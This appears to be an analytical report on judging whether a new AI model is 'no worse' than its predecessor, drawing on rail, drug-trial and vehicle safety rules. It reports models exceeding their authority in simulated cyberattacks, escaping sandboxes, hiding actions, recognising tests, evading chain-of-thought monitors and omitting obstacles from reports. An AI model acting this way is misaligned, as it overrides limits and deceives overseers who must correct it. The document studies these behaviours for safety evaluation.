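OpenAI's claims about cyberattacks changed in this way in 2026. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 system card that Sol and its sister model Terra could find weaknesses in software but couldn't complete an attack on a well-defended target without human help. Their successor, GPT-6 Astra, reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards now had to stop criminals from using the model for such attacks and stop the model from taking unauthorised action itself.

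AISI later compared the models on a simulated company network with strong defences. Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median cost of a run fell from $429 for GPT-6 Astra to $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders watched the network. The network was also smaller and simpler than most companies' networks, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could break into any real company. But it does prevent a developer from arguing that the model is safe because it can't break in, since that argument would need evidence that the model fails against such targets.

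Suppose that two models each comply with 1% of requests for help with an attack, and that attackers send each model 10,000 such requests a year. Each model then complies with 100 requests a year. If the new model's help is good enough for an attack to succeed half the time, and its predecessor's help never is, the new model enables 50 successful attacks a year and its predecessor enables none.

The two models have equal refusal rates, but the predecessor's safety case relied on *s* being close to zero, not on its refusal rate, so nobody had to decide whether complying with 1% of requests was acceptable. The developer must decide this for the first time with the new model, and matching the predecessor's rate doesn't help. The EU Code of Practice partly guards against this problem by denying its exemptions to a model whose dangerous capabilities have materially increased.

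An ability can also improve without the developer aiming for it. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi writes that Anthropic chose not to train Opus 5 on cyber tasks. He still judges its dangerous abilities to be closer to those of Mythos 5, the company's stronger model, than to those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. A developer should therefore retest every inability claim after an update, including claims about abilities it tried not to improve.

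### Anthropic's best-aligned and riskiest model

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin on almost everything it could measure. It also believed the model probably posed more alignment-related risk than any other it had released.

Anthropic explains this with an analogy. A seasoned mountain guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the expert for harder climbs and follow them to more dangerous places. The expert's greater caution may not make up for the added danger.

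Mythos Preview involves all four factors. It had a lower *p* because it misbehaved less often, but it was much better at software engineering and cybersecurity, which made it better at getting round restrictions. Anthropic's staff trusted it more, so they used it widely, often with more access and less frequent human involvement than earlier models. When it failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. In rare cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview appeared to hide what they had done.

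Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The report doesn't cover the risk from external use, because Anthropic had greatly reduced it by limiting outside access to a small group of customers.

The increase in capability also weakened the evidence from earlier models. Anthropic had previously argued that because its models had shown no sign of pursuing dangerous goals during heavy use, a new model trained in a similar way probably wouldn't have such goals either. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the capability gap between it and Opus 4.6 was larger than the gaps between previous releases.

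A related argument depends on the model being unable to keep secrets reliably. Anthropic believes this would expose a model with hidden goals. In one test, models try to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When the models wrote out long reasoning, earlier ones almost never succeeded undetected, while Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic still considers this ability low, but the argument will no longer hold if the rate keeps rising.

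The company's description of the risk has since changed from "very low" to "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports that misalignment risk "remains" low for the model Anthropic released in November 2026, and tentatively agrees. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, so we can't calculate from them how much the risk has grown.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but an independent test found Astra worse on one important behaviour.

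| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test based on the July attack on Hugging Face: the model exceeded its authority | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks: flags for more serious misbehaviour | Used as the baseline | About half as many |
| AISI's simulations: the model completed an attack outside the permitted scope | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |

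The figures in the first row come from The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, and those in the last from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In AISI's simulations, the older GPT-5.5 completed none of these supply chain attacks, which targeted software suppliers whose products other organisations install.

AISI tested Astra on simulated targets before its release, with the classifiers that normally block such attacks switched off. When AISI made the limits of the task more explicit, the attacks became much rarer but didn't stop. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra might therefore do better than the test suggests in a workplace where a person answers such requests, though the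 test is more realistic for workplaces where nobody does.

OpenAI and AISI may have reached different results partly because OpenAI's test was based on a known incident, and a developer can work on a known failure without fixing others that resemble it. AISI also drew on earlier incidents, and it warned that a full assessment has to find new kinds of failure as well.

The other reason is that AISI's figures count completed attacks, so they combine *p* and *s*. Suppose both models were equally willing to attack and tried to in 30% of runs, an invented figure. Sol would complete an attack in 6.3% of runs if 21% of its attempts succeeded, and Astra in 29.2% if 97% succeeded. Greater skill is unlikely to explain the whole difference, however, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often.

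### How equal scores can hide a decline

Equal scores can mislead if the new model recognises tests more often than its predecessor. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of its alignment tests and then generally behaved "unusually well" (Tangermann, *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*).

If a model's true violation rate is *p*, and it recognises a share *a* of tests and never commits a violation in those, its measured violation rate is *p*(1 − *a*). If both models commit 4 violations per 1,000 test tasks, but the predecessor recognises 20% of tests and the new model recognises 60%, the predecessor's true rate is 5 per 1,000 and the new model's is 10.

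Models do seem to recognize tests more often. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

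Developers can check for this effect. Anthropic suppressed the internal signals in Mythos Preview that are associated with recognising a test, then tested the model again. The model cooperated modestly more with harmful instructions, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little. Anthropic relies most on monitoring its own staff's real use of a model, where there is no test to recognise. The most worrying behaviour in the early trials of Mythos Preview appeared during this use, and the company's standard tests had not revealed it.

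#### Harder to monitor

Many advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another AI system, can read this text and raise an alarm if the model plans to do something forbidden. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor this way than Sol, because it is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what it writes.

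On one set of tasks, Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors during sabotage tasks. In most of these tests, researchers told the model to avoid detection, so the results measure ability rather than inclination. But OpenAI's standard tests also found a decline, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

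Weaker monitoring raises *s* without affecting *p*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both models commit violations equally often, but monitors catch 95% of the predecessor's and only 80% of the new model's. The share they miss rises from 5% to 20%, so four times as many violations get through.

GPT-6.2 Astra comes closest to being a more capable model with equal safety scores. It was the first model OpenAI released after judging that it had reached the High threshold for AI research. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's finding that it performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, the newer model showed more signs of recognising tests, was better at evading monitoring in some of them, and more often left known obstacles out of its reports.

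According to thezvi, similar scores in these circumstances mean that "we are losing ground". The concern is reasonable, but the scores alone can't prove it. A model that shows more signs of recognising tests may just mention its suspicions more often, and OpenAI also applied stronger safeguards to the new model than to any before it.

### The case that more capable models are safer

Greater ability can make a model safer. A weak model may delete the wrong folder because it misunderstood a request, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a web page because it can't tell them from its user's. OpenAI found that Astra was much less likely than Sol to cause data loss or make unauthorised transactions in realistic workplace tests. In OpenAI's internal tests of hidden instructions, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, making successful attacks about 18 times rarer.

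Training can also greatly reduce deliberate rule-breaking while models become more capable. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer system that the models weren't supposed to leave. Most scenarios couldn't be solved without escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

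Test recognition could explain part of this fall, since Mythos 5.2's outputs most often suggested that it was being tested. But it probably doesn't explain all of it, because Opus 5.5's outputs suggested this less often and its result was almost the same, at 3.3%.

Safeguards outside the model have improved too. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, says the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users let the model use tools.

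Defenders also benefit from capable models. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find weaknesses in its Firefox browser, and one of its engineers reports that each round has left fewer and subtler ones. Once Mozilla repairs a weakness, attackers can no longer use it, whichever model they have.

Such gains are large enough only if they offset the rise in the other factors. In the invented example at the start of this section, use, success and harm together rose 30-fold. If *p* fell about 12.6-fold, as it did between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, the new model would still have 2.4 times its predecessor's risk. If use had stayed the same, success and harm together would have risen only tenfold, and the same fall in *p* would make the new model slightly safer.

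A safeguard that offset one model's greater ability may also be less effective with the next. AISI has warned that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

### What would show a net improvement?

To claim that a more capable model is safer overall, a developer needs evidence on every factor.

| Factor | Evidence of an improvement | Public evidence on GPT-6 Astra compared with Sol |
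|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | A forecast of how many tasks people will assign and how long they will be, then actual figures after release | OpenAI's safety overview has no forecast |
| Violation rate | Lower rates in independent tests, in new situations and in monitored real use | OpenAI's tests and AISI's disagree |
| Chance of success | Fewer deliberate attacks and planted violations get past the complete set of safeguards | The model is more able and harder to monitor, but OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards |
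| Harm per success | Tighter limits on access, and less serious incidents | Depends on the access that each customer allows |

The developer then has to combine the results cautiously. Suppose it is confident that the violation rate has fallen at least 20-fold and that the other three factors together have risen no more than eightfold. The new model's risk is then at most 40% of its predecessor's. If the developer can be confident only of a threefold fall, it can't claim an improvement.

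The evidence on OpenAI's update doesn't yet support such a calculation. None of the results compared here come from a test of both models with all their safeguards on, in realistic tasks as long as those people now assign. Without such a test, a reader can reasonably believe that Astra causes fewer everyday accidents than Sol and still not know whether it is less likely to cause a disaster.

After release, the developer can check its forecast against recorded incidents, but it has to allow for changes in detection, which it can measure by planting known violations and counting how many the monitors catch. Suppose the monitors recorded 40 incidents with the predecessor and caught 80% of the planted violations, which suggests about 50 incidents in total. With the new model, they recorded 30 incidents and caught 50% of the planted violations, which suggests about 60. Recorded incidents fell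 by a quarter, but the estimated total rose by a fifth.

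## Must every hazard be no worse, or only the total?

A model that does less harm overall than its predecessor can still be worse on one hazard. Whether it then counts as "no worse" depends on the standard. A total standard adds up the harm from all hazards and requires that the sum not rise. A per-hazard standard sets a separate limit for each hazard, so less harm from one can't make up for more harm from another.

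Let *f*ᵢ be the expected number of incidents a year for hazard *i*, and *w*ᵢ its weight, the harm that each incident does. The total standard is

Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ(N) ≤ Σ *w*ᵢ*f*ᵢ(B) + *d*,

and the per-hazard standard is

*f*ᵢ(N) ≤ *f*ᵢ(B) + *d*ᵢ for every *i*.

The per-hazard standard doesn't require reviewers to weight the hazards. If the margins are zero, a model that meets this standard also meets the total standard, whatever weights a reviewer chooses. A model that is worse on even one hazard will fail the total standard under some weights, because a reviewer could put nearly all the weight on that hazard.

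### Four hazards and a disputed weight

In this invented example, the unit of harm is one successful fraud.

| Hazard | Weight per incident | Predecessor's incidents per year | New model's incidents per year | Change in weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files | 0.1 | 10,000 | 7,000 | −300 |
| Harmful medical advice | 2 | 500 | 375 | −250 |
| Fraud with the model's help | 1 | 1,000 | 1,050 | +50 |
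| Attack that kills 1,000 people | 1 million | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | +100 |

The total falls from 3,100 units to 2,700, a 13% improvement, although the chance of a deadly attack doubles. But this result depends on giving the attack a weight of 1 million, which equates one death with 1,000 frauds. If a reviewer thinks a death is as bad as 10,000 frauds, the weight becomes 10 million and the total rises from 4,000 to 4,500. The total rises whenever a death counts as more than 5,000 frauds, and reasonable people could choose a figure above or below that.

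The probability matters as much as the weight. If the true chance of an attack rose from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the new model would be worse even with the lower weight. The verdict therefore depends on the product of a disputed weight and a probability that nobody can measure directly.

### What French rules allow designers to offset

The word "globally" in GAME suggests that only the total must be no worse, but STRMTG doesn't allow fewer individual accidents to offset more collective (mass) ones, so the two can't simply be added together. Collective accidents, such as derailments, collisions and fires, are treated separately because they are more severe and provoke a stronger public reaction than individual ones, such as a train hitting a pedestrian. The guide for metros and tramways doesn't explicitly forbid offsetting more individual accidents with fewer collective ones.

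Designers have more freedom to choose between safeguards. If they can justify it, they may compensate for a structural weakness by strengthening another part of the structure or by setting an operating or maintenance rule. For example, a tramway operator might lower the speed limit at a bend with poor visibility. An applicant that relies on compensating measures must still demonstrate safety for each potential accident.

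An AI developer could apply the same logic if retraining made a model refuse fewer requests for help with chemical weapons. The developer could compensate by adding a classifier that blocks those requests, but not by showing that the new model deletes fewer files.

STRMTG refuses to count lives saved when travellers switch from riskier transport, and this keeps standards from falling. Similarly, an AI developer that took credit for drawing users away from a careless rival could release a series of models, each worse than the last, as long as each was safer than the rival's.

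STRMTG's 2025 guide for automated road transport still lets applicants compensate for one safeguard with another, and still bans counting switched travellers. It doesn't repeat the rule on collective accidents, but it requires applicants to show no regression for each difference from the reference system.

STRMTG's accompanying technical guide combines totals with separate limits. An applicant can set an overall target for collisions and, if the data are detailed enough, a further target for collisions at junctions. Engineers can then allow more risk from one fault and less from another, as long as they meet every target. Where data are too scarce for numerical targets, they must reduce each risk to an acceptable level, except for a "tolerable" risk that they can't reasonably reduce without threatening the system's existence. The applicant must justify accepting such a risk, disclose it in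 the conclusions of the safety demonstration and monitor it in service.

### The debate over positive risk balance

People who work on automated vehicles disagree about the same question. The best-known standard for total risk is positive risk balance, which requires a computer driver to be at least as safe overall as human drivers. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, trace the idea to a 2017 German ethics commission. The commission considered licensing automated vehicles justifiable only if they were expected to do less harm than human drivers.

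Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a law professor, consider a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. One of their objections is that harm can shift to other people. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that automation cuts US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights.

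In his other example, robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple, from the 2022 figure of 7,522 to about 22,600 a year. Total deaths would fall by more than 40%, but people who couldn't afford a robotaxi would face three times the risk on foot. According to Koopman and Widen, a 2020 European Commission report recommended that no category of road user face more risk, even if the total falls.

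Koopman thinks better weights wouldn't solve the problem, because any weighted total allows one group's safety concerns to override another's. He prefers "satisficing", an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, in which a design must reach a threshold on every requirement. His requirements include positive risk balance, obeying the rules of the road, and not substantially raising the risk to any identifiable group. Once a vehicle meets them all, he sees no reason to delay it for further improvements.

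A total can also hide a component that has become worse. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis in which early users of a driving automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off. The cars were still much safer than the average US vehicle, which had fewer modern safety features. Anyone comparing the cars with that average would have credited the automation with a benefit that came from other equipment.

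Koopman and Widen also object that companies can't measure the total early enough. US drivers had about one fatality per 74 million miles, while each robotaxi company claimed perhaps one to three million miles. This objection is a weaker argument for separate limits, because each hazard has even fewer events than the total.

People who would compare only the totals reply that delay leads to more deaths. Koopman and Widen cite Kalra and Groves, whose 2017 report popularised the view that automated vehicles should go on the road once they are 10% safer than human drivers. In Koopman's school-crossing example, 30,000 more people would die each year if humans kept driving. He acknowledges that the example is extreme and that saving lives overall is good. He proposes starting with vehicles that perhaps save fewer lives but meet the other requirements. This works if such vehicles are available,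 but the choice is much harder if they aren't.

Much of Koopman's argument is a prediction about what the public will accept. The case of Cruise gives it some support. Cruise, a robotaxi company, had to shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, even though it claimed, based on its data, a dramatic positive risk balance, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. But public anger doesn't settle whether a reviewer should reject a vehicle that would save lives.

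The table of four hazards raises the same difficulty for AI. If a reviewer rejects the new model, users will suffer 3,000 more incidents of deleted files and 125 more cases of harmful medical advice each year. Training often improves some behaviours and worsens others, so a strict per-hazard rule could block many updates that reduce harm overall. However, the model's users benefit from fewer deleted files, while the victims of fraud or an attack may never have used it.

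The strictness of a per-hazard rule also depends on how finely the developer divides the hazards. Harmful medical advice could count as one hazard, or as 20 if each branch of medicine is counted separately. With 20, it is more likely that at least one will get worse, or appear to.

### The cost of 20 separate tests

Suppose a developer tests 20 hazards independently and flags any increase in failures that is significant at the 5% level. If the new model is exactly as safe as the old one on every hazard, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

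The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test then uses a threshold of 0.25%. The chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%, but the developer will miss more real regressions. The table shows the effect for a hazard whose failure rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, when the developer first sends 5,000 prompts to each model.

| Procedure for each hazard | Chance of any false alarm in 20 tests | Chance of catching the regression |
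|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 64% | 73% |
| One test at 0.25% | 5% | 29% |
| A test at 5%, then a second at 5% with 5,000 new prompts | 5% | 53% |
| A test at 5%, then a second at 5% with 20,000 new prompts | 5% | 73% |

The correction raises the share of missed regressions from 27% to 71%. Retesting with new prompts is better if the developer has the resources. When the models are equally safe, only about one hazard in 20 will need a second test, so the developer can make that test large.

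Non-inferiority tests have the opposite problem. If the new model has to pass all 20 tests, the developer doesn't need to correct the 5% threshold for multiple testing. A model that is worse by the full margin on any hazard has at most a 5% chance of passing that hazard's test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 20. But a safe model can easily fail. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, a model that is as safe as its predecessor on every hazard has only about a 1% chance of passing all 20 (0.8²⁰).

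To raise this chance to 80%, the developer needs about 98.9% power in each test. In the earlier example, with a failure rate of 1% and a margin of 0.5 percentage points, each test then requires about 12,200 prompts per model instead of 4,900. Testing 20 such hazards requires about 245,000 per model.

### Single cases and negative flips

Even a model that improves on every hazard can fail in situations that its predecessor handled correctly. Courts judge such cases individually. Koopman and Widen point out that 40 years of perfect driving don't excuse someone who runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash. They argue that a computer driver that halves road deaths should still be held responsible when it drives negligently.

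Machine learning researchers call these new failures negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2021) describes a way to reduce them in image classifiers by training the new model to stay close to the old one, especially on images the old one had classified correctly. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) extends this work to language models, using a small add-on trained to keep an updated model consistent with its predecessor. The add-on reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 2. Both papers are about correct answers to ordinary tasks, so they don't show that the methods would preserve safe behaviour.

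A model can improve on average and still have many negative flips. Suppose the predecessor complies with 50 of 5,000 dangerous requests and the new model with 40. The new model may have fixed 35 of the predecessor's failures, kept 15 and added 25. An attacker who failed with one of those 25 requests on the predecessor will now succeed.

A rule against all negative flips would be unworkable, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of complying with each of 5,000 dangerous requests. If the developer tests the model twice on every request, it will comply the second time with about 50 requests that it refused the first time. The developer therefore has to run both the old and new versions several times on each request, and compare the old version with itself to see how many flips are due to chance.

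A developer can still set a strict rule for a small set of cases, such as past incidents and requests that could lead to mass deaths. For the rest, it can inspect the worst new failures and look for a pattern. If most of the 25 involve the same chemical, for example, they may point to a hazard that the developer hadn't listed separately.

### A mixed rule

A mixed rule could treat catastrophic hazards separately and allow limited trade-offs among the rest:

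- For a catastrophic hazard, the new model may not exceed its predecessor's risk by more than a very small margin, whatever happens to the other hazards.
- Each of the other hazards may rise by at most 10%, and their weighted total may not rise.

The 10% is only an illustration. As in the French guides, the developer may add a safeguard against the same hazard, but may not count the harm avoided when users leave a riskier product.

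The new model in the four-hazard example meets the second condition. Although fraud rises by 5%, the weighted total for the three ordinary hazards falls from 3,000 to 2,500. These weights are also open to dispute, but the result is less sensitive to them. The total would rise only if a fraud counted for more than 11 times as much as it does in the table. But the model fails the first condition because the chance of a deadly attack doubles.

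Suppose the developer adds a classifier that halves the chance of an attack, bringing it back to 0.0001 a year.

| Rule | Original new model | New model with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Total, with a weight of 1 million for an attack | Passes | Passes |
| Total, with a weight of 10 million for an attack | Fails | Passes |
| No hazard may rise at all | Fails | Fails, because fraud rises |
| Mixed rule | Fails | Passes |

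The developer can't confirm the classifier's effect by counting attacks, so it has to compare how often the steps that could lead to one occur, such as each model giving usable help and the safeguards missing it. It should also record the model's risk without the classifier, which is still twice the predecessor's. Otherwise, anyone who later removes or weakens the classifier may not know how much risk it was offsetting.

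The developer could set a lower cap for harm to people who don't use the model. If the cap for fraud were 3%, for example, the 5% rise would block the release until the developer reduced it to 3% or less.

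## How do small regressions add up over many releases?

The mixed rule lets an ordinary hazard rise by up to 10% in one release. If a developer used the full allowance in twelve consecutive releases, a 1% failure rate would grow to about 3.1% (1% × 1.1¹²). If each release added 0.1 percentage points instead, the rate would reach 2.2%. In both cases, the final model would fail more than twice as often as the original, even though each release was only slightly worse than the one before.

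With a margin of zero, "no worse" carries over from one release to the next. If model C is no worse than B, and B is no worse than A, then C is no worse than A. With a larger margin *d*, the allowances add up. Let Rₖ be the risk of the *k*th release after a baseline that met the limit T. The comparisons then guarantee only that

Rₖ ≤ T + *k* × *d*.

The earlier example had a limit of one in ten million per year and a margin of one in a hundred million, so the tenth release can reach twice the limit.

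Twelve releases take about nine months at the pace of Anthropic's launches between June and November 2026. They would take about two years within a single product line, where each model replaces the last.

### Why can every test miss the drift?

Each small regression is much harder to detect than the total change. The table shows how many prompts per model it takes to detect a rise of 10% per release, with a one-sided error rate of 5% and 80% power.

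| Release | True failure rate | Prompts to detect the latest step | Prompts to detect the change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| 3 | 1.33% | 106,000 | 13,000 |
| 6 | 1.77% | 79,000 | 2,800 |
| 9 | 2.36% | 59,000 | 1,100 |
| 12 | 3.14% | 44,000 | 545 |

A developer that compares the twelfth release with the original model can find the problem in an afternoon. If it only compares each release with the one before, it needs tens of thousands of prompts per comparison to detect the decline. With 5,000 prompts per model, a test for significant degradation would flag the first update about 12% of the time. That is not much higher than the 5% rate at which it would flag harmless updates by chance, so staff could easily dismiss the warning.

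A non-inferiority test doesn't stop small regressions from adding up. With a margin of 0.5 points and 20,000 prompts per model, the first update would pass about 99% of the time. That is the correct result, because a rise of 0.1 points is within the margin, and the update would pass a larger test even more reliably.

### How much drift is likely?

Twelve regressions in a row are the worst case. If each release were equally likely to raise or lower the failure rate by 0.1 points, the chance of twelve rises would be 1 in 4,096. Gains and losses would partly cancel, and the total change would average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. Even so, about one in five such series would end at least 0.4 points worse than it began.

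Selecting among candidate models can push changes in the failure rate in one direction. Suppose a developer trains ten candidates for each release and picks the one users rate highest. The candidates' failure rates vary around the predecessor's with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and correlate at 0.3 with users' ratings, perhaps because users dislike refusals. The highest-rated of ten candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean rating, so the failure rate rises by about 0.3 × 1.54 × 0.1, or 0.046 points, per release.

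After twelve releases, the expected rise is 0.55 points, and the random part has a standard deviation of about 0.34 points. The expected rise grows in proportion to the number of releases, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number, so selection matters more relative to the random part as releases accumulate.

Selection can also lower the failure rate over time if the developer measures a hazard and rejects candidates that are worse on it. The failure rate is therefore most likely to drift upward for hazards that nobody measures. For example, OpenAI was not measuring sycophancy when it began to train GPT-4o on users' ratings.

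### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this problem "bio-creep". A new drug can win approval by being nearly as good as the current standard, then become the standard for the next drug. After several such steps, patients may receive a drug that barely works. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, used simulations to estimate how often this would happen.

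Each simulated chain had 11 trials. The first compared a drug with a placebo, and the other ten each compared a new drug with the current standard. Patients on placebo suffered the event that the first drug was meant to prevent, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Approval required evidence that a new drug kept at least half of the standard's benefit on a logarithmic scale. Three drugs in a row that each kept exactly half would reduce this ratio from 1.5 to 1.05. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted a drug with a ratio of 1.10 or less as ineffective.

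They ran 1,000 chains for each of nine assumptions about the quality of new drugs. The table gives the range across these assumptions. Larger trials continued until more patients had suffered the event.

| Condition | Chains that approved an ineffective drug, with 100 events per trial | The same, with 500 events per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 0% to 6.0% | 0% to 1.0% |
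| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 0% to 13.3% | 0% to 3.5% |
| The share who can benefit falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 0% to 16.3% | 0% to 10.2% |

Creep was therefore rare when a drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, as statisticians suppose under the "constancy assumption". When the effect declined steadily, larger trials helped much less, because more data makes a comparison more precise but doesn't correct an outdated belief about how well the standard drug works.

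In one setting with a steady decline, no chain approved an ineffective drug when new drugs were on average slightly worse than the first drug. When new drugs were worse than the *current standard* by the same average amount, 23% of chains approved one. This rose to 44% when the analysis also ignored the uncertainty about the standard's benefit.

Errors in the first trial had lasting effects. In one setting, 19 of the 1,000 chains approved an ineffective drug, typically for the first time in the ninth trial. In these chains, the first trial had overestimated the original drug's benefit by more than in the others, so later drugs could be worse by a larger amount and still be approved.

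AI updates resemble the less favourable simulations in some ways. A developer often builds a new model from its predecessor or with similar methods, so the candidates' quality moves with the baseline. Users' tasks and attackers' methods also change between releases. In the main simulations, a new drug became the next baseline only if its estimated benefit was higher than the current baseline's, whereas a new AI model normally becomes the next baseline once the developer releases it. These conditions suggest that creep is possible in AI, but the simulated percentages don't apply to AI.

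*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) defines bio-creep more broadly, to include new drugs with meaningfully less benefit. By that definition, the table understates the problem. In one setting that Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined in detail, an ineffective drug was approved in only 0.6% of chains, but about 5% of all approved drugs had less than half of the first drug's benefit.

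Faulty trials can speed up the creep. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, because the two groups become more alike. A developer would have a similar problem if a software fault sent some of the new model's test prompts to the old model.

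*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the choice of margin doesn't prevent a loss of effect on average. It suggests that researchers may set wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. AI developers have the same incentive to set wide margins.

### How do European railways count small changes?

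Under the European railway regulation, a company must carry out a full risk assessment only for a significant change. A company could otherwise avoid the assessment indefinitely by making only small changes, so Article 4 includes a criterion called additionality. When the company judges whether a new change is significant, it must take into account "all recent safety-related changes" that "were not judged to be significant".

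The European Commission explains in the regulation's preamble that the company counts changes to the same part of the system since its last full risk assessment under the regulation, or since the regulation entered into force in 2013, whichever is later. The company then decides whether "the totality of such changes" is significant.

ORR, the British rail regulator, applies the same criterion and forbids companies to split a significant change into smaller ones to avoid the assessment. Its guidance suggests that companies consider additionality first, because this determines which changes they are judging.

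EPSF limits the work by requiring the company to combine changes only when they contribute to the same hazard. The combined change is significant if it affects safety, could lead to a fatal accident in a realistic worst case, and is either novel or complex.

An AI developer could apply the criterion to a year of updates. In this invented example, it fully assessed its model in January.

| Month | Update | Hazard that the update could increase |
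|---|---|---|
| March | Retraining makes the model more persistent | Unauthorised actions |
| May | The model's browser can now fill in and submit forms | Unauthorised actions |
| July | Retraining reduces needless refusals of chemistry questions | Help with chemical weapons |
| September | The model stops asking for permission before routine steps | Unauthorised actions |

The September update looks like a minor convenience on its own, but combined with the March and May updates, it produces a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, can place orders on the web, and consults its user less often. The developer should treat the three updates as one significant change and assess the model fully before the September release.

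Sorting updates by hazard is harder for AI than for railways. The developer meant the July retraining to change only the model's answers about chemistry, but it could also have made the model more likely to exceed its authority. Unless tests show otherwise, each retraining should count towards every hazard that depends on the model's behaviour.

The railway rule also leaves a lot to the company's judgement. ORR notes that the regulation sets no thresholds for the criteria. It also notes that the independent assessor can't question the company's decision that a change isn't significant, though ORR can check how the company reached that decision. An AI developer that adopted the rule would need to set its own thresholds, preferably before the first update.

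### Four ways to limit the drift

To limit accumulated regressions, a developer can compare releases with a fixed anchor, set a cumulative budget, shrink the margin, or repeat the full assessment. For a failure rate that starts at 1%, the table shows how many prompts each remedy needs and how far it lets the rate rise. The prompt numbers assume 80% power and a new model exactly as safe as the one it is tested against. The limits on the rise hold only if every test result is correct.

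| Rule | Largest rise over twelve releases | Prompts per model for each release |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 0.5 points against the predecessor only | 6 points | 4,900 |
| Margin of 0.5 points against a fixed anchor | 0.5 points | 4,900 |
| Budget of 0.5 points, divided equally among twelve comparisons with the predecessor | 0.5 points | 705,000 |
| Margin of 0.25 points against the predecessor, halved after each release | Just under 0.5 points | 19,600 for the first release, 20 million for the sixth |
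| Margin of 0.5 points against the predecessor, with a full assessment after every six releases | 3 points between assessments, and never above the absolute limit at an assessment | 4,900, plus the full assessments |

#### A fixed anchor

A fixed anchor is a fully assessed earlier version that the developer compares every later release against. In the example where each release is 10% worse than the last, the fifth release is outside the margin because its true failure rate is above 1.5%. The test would probably have stopped the series earlier, because the fourth release, at 1.46%, has only about a 7% chance of passing.

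The developer still needs to compare each release with its immediate predecessor. If the anchor fails on 1% of prompts and the predecessor on 0.4%, a new model that fails on 1.3% could pass the comparison with the anchor even though it has lost all the recent improvement. Running three models instead of two increases the amount of testing by half.

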